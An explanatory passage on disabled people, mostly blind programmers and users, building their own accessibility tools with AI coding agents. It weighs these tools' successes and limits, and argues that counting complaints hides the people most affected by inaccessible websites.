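In *Can we talk about vibe coding?*, a forum thread that Doll Eye started in 2026, a blind Python developer who posts as "mr grieves" describes using a coding agent to work around an accessibility problem. An update to Bitbucket, a service for storing and reviewing code, had made a feature he needed for work almost impossible to use with a screen reader. After about eight months without a fix, he asked Codex to build a replacement as a Mac app. He had never written a Mac app, but he had something useful after about eight hours over three days. He told Codex to support the screen reader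 but still had to point out where the app didn't. "I shouldn't have to do this," he wrote, though he was grateful for the option.

He knew how to program, but *DIY Accessibility* (2026), in the American Foundation for the Blind's magazine AccessWorld, is by someone with essentially no coding knowledge. The author thinks agents could be very valuable because they let many more people fix inaccessible software or build their own versions. The results can also help others. The foundation's *A11y Gaming* (2026) describes blind players navigating the action game Hades with modifications written using Claude Code. The game already had distinct sounds for nearly every action, and the modifications reduced the damage from hazards that sighted players can avoid more easily.

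These are success stories, and people are less likely to write about projects that failed. *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026) records both successes and failures. Over two months, five blind and low-vision people used GitHub Copilot to build 37 tools that interpret what a phone's camera sees. One tool sorted post, and another helped its maker find an Uber, a task for which he knew of no product he could buy. The participants improved their tools by telling the agent what they had tried, what had happened and what they had expected. One participant built a light detector that describes brightness in words, because the existing one uses only tones, which a deafblind person can't hear.

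Several tools failed, including all of one participant's first five. In another case, a blind participant wanted to hear where food was on a plate, using clock positions. The project's general instructions allowed only the upper half of the clock, because they assumed the user was walking and anything lower would be behind them. A coding agent that follows a fixed accessibility skill could make the same kind of mistake.

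All five participants were comfortable with technology and co-wrote the paper, so the study shows what experts can do rather than what most blind people could do. The agents also have to be accessible. A user named James told GitHub that decorative formatting in Copilot's command-line version created noise for his screen reader. GitHub had already added a mode that removed the noise, but he hadn't known about it.

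### Who does the work

In *Band-aid accessibility*, the accessibility specialist Eggert supports anyone who uses coding tools to remove barriers, but worries about relying on them. Eggert expects privately built versions to fall behind the software they replace. Disabled people would also have to pay for the tools, a "disability tax", and companies may do less if they assume that users will fix problems themselves.

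The burden on users is well documented. One programmer told Cha and colleagues about spending evenings working around inaccessible software and then going to work after two hours' sleep. Some employers banned the tools that their blind staff had built. Agents have made building a tool much faster since those interviews in 2024, but tools still need maintenance, and mr grieves admits that he doesn't know what his app's code does or whether it is safe to share.

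Eggert's prediction about companies is less certain, though people can sometimes put pressure on them with a homemade tool. When companies told blind programmers that a product could not be made accessible, some wrote a working prototype to prove otherwise. Agents make such prototypes easier to build. But a prototype has this effect only if its maker sends it to the company and someone there acts on it. A tool kept on one person's computer doesn't help other users, and its maker may stop complaining.

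Building a replacement also isn't practical for most websites. Mr Grieves could connect his app to Bitbucket because Bitbucket offers an interface for other programs. The clinic's website may not have one, and a patient can't build a new app for every business they deal with.

A browser extension that repairs any page as it loads would avoid this problem. Wanscher and colleagues built one that uses a language model to change a page's styles. The model runs on the user's computer because the extension sees everything they browse. In 100 trials with five small models, the changes improved the page 24 times and made it worse 20 times. Newer or larger models would probably do better. The researchers also built a safeguard that accepts a change only if it reduces the number of violations, and in a test it rejected all 126 harmful changes. But the safeguard can catch only the harm its checks measure,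 and changing styles can't give the clinic's `div` a role or keyboard access. Even if the extension repaired the page perfectly, the clinic wouldn't learn that anything was wrong.

### People who leave without complaining

Complaints come from people who notice a fault, believe that reporting it is worthwhile and can use the means of reporting it. A patient who is new to screen readers may blame themselves, and the clinic's contact form may have the same barriers as its booking form. Counting complaints can therefore give the wrong priorities. Suppose the clinic's site has two faults:

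| Fault | Patients affected | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost focus slows down experienced screen-reader users | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| An unclear calendar makes new screen-reader users give up | 100 | 1% | 1 |

If the clinic ranks faults by complaints, it will fix the lost focus first, although the calendar fault affects five times as many people and stops them from booking. GitHub runs the same risk when it raises the priority of faults that several people report. Its severity ratings reduce the risk, but only for faults that someone has already found.

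Even fewer people sue, because suing takes more time and money than writing a message. People who build their own tools are an unusual group too. Some people also stop noticing what they lack. A participant in the study by Seehorn and colleagues said many blind people, himself included, get so used to their workarounds that they find it hard to imagine anything different.

The clinic's own records won't identify these patients either. Websites can't detect from the browser that a visitor uses a screen reader, so a blind patient who gives up looks like anyone else who closed the page. Some of these patients will phone instead, and the receptionist could ask every caller whether they tried to book online and where they got stuck. That would cost almost nothing and reach people who would never write a complaint, but it would miss patients who went to another clinic. To learn what stopped them,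 the clinic would have to pay disabled people who have never used its site to try it.
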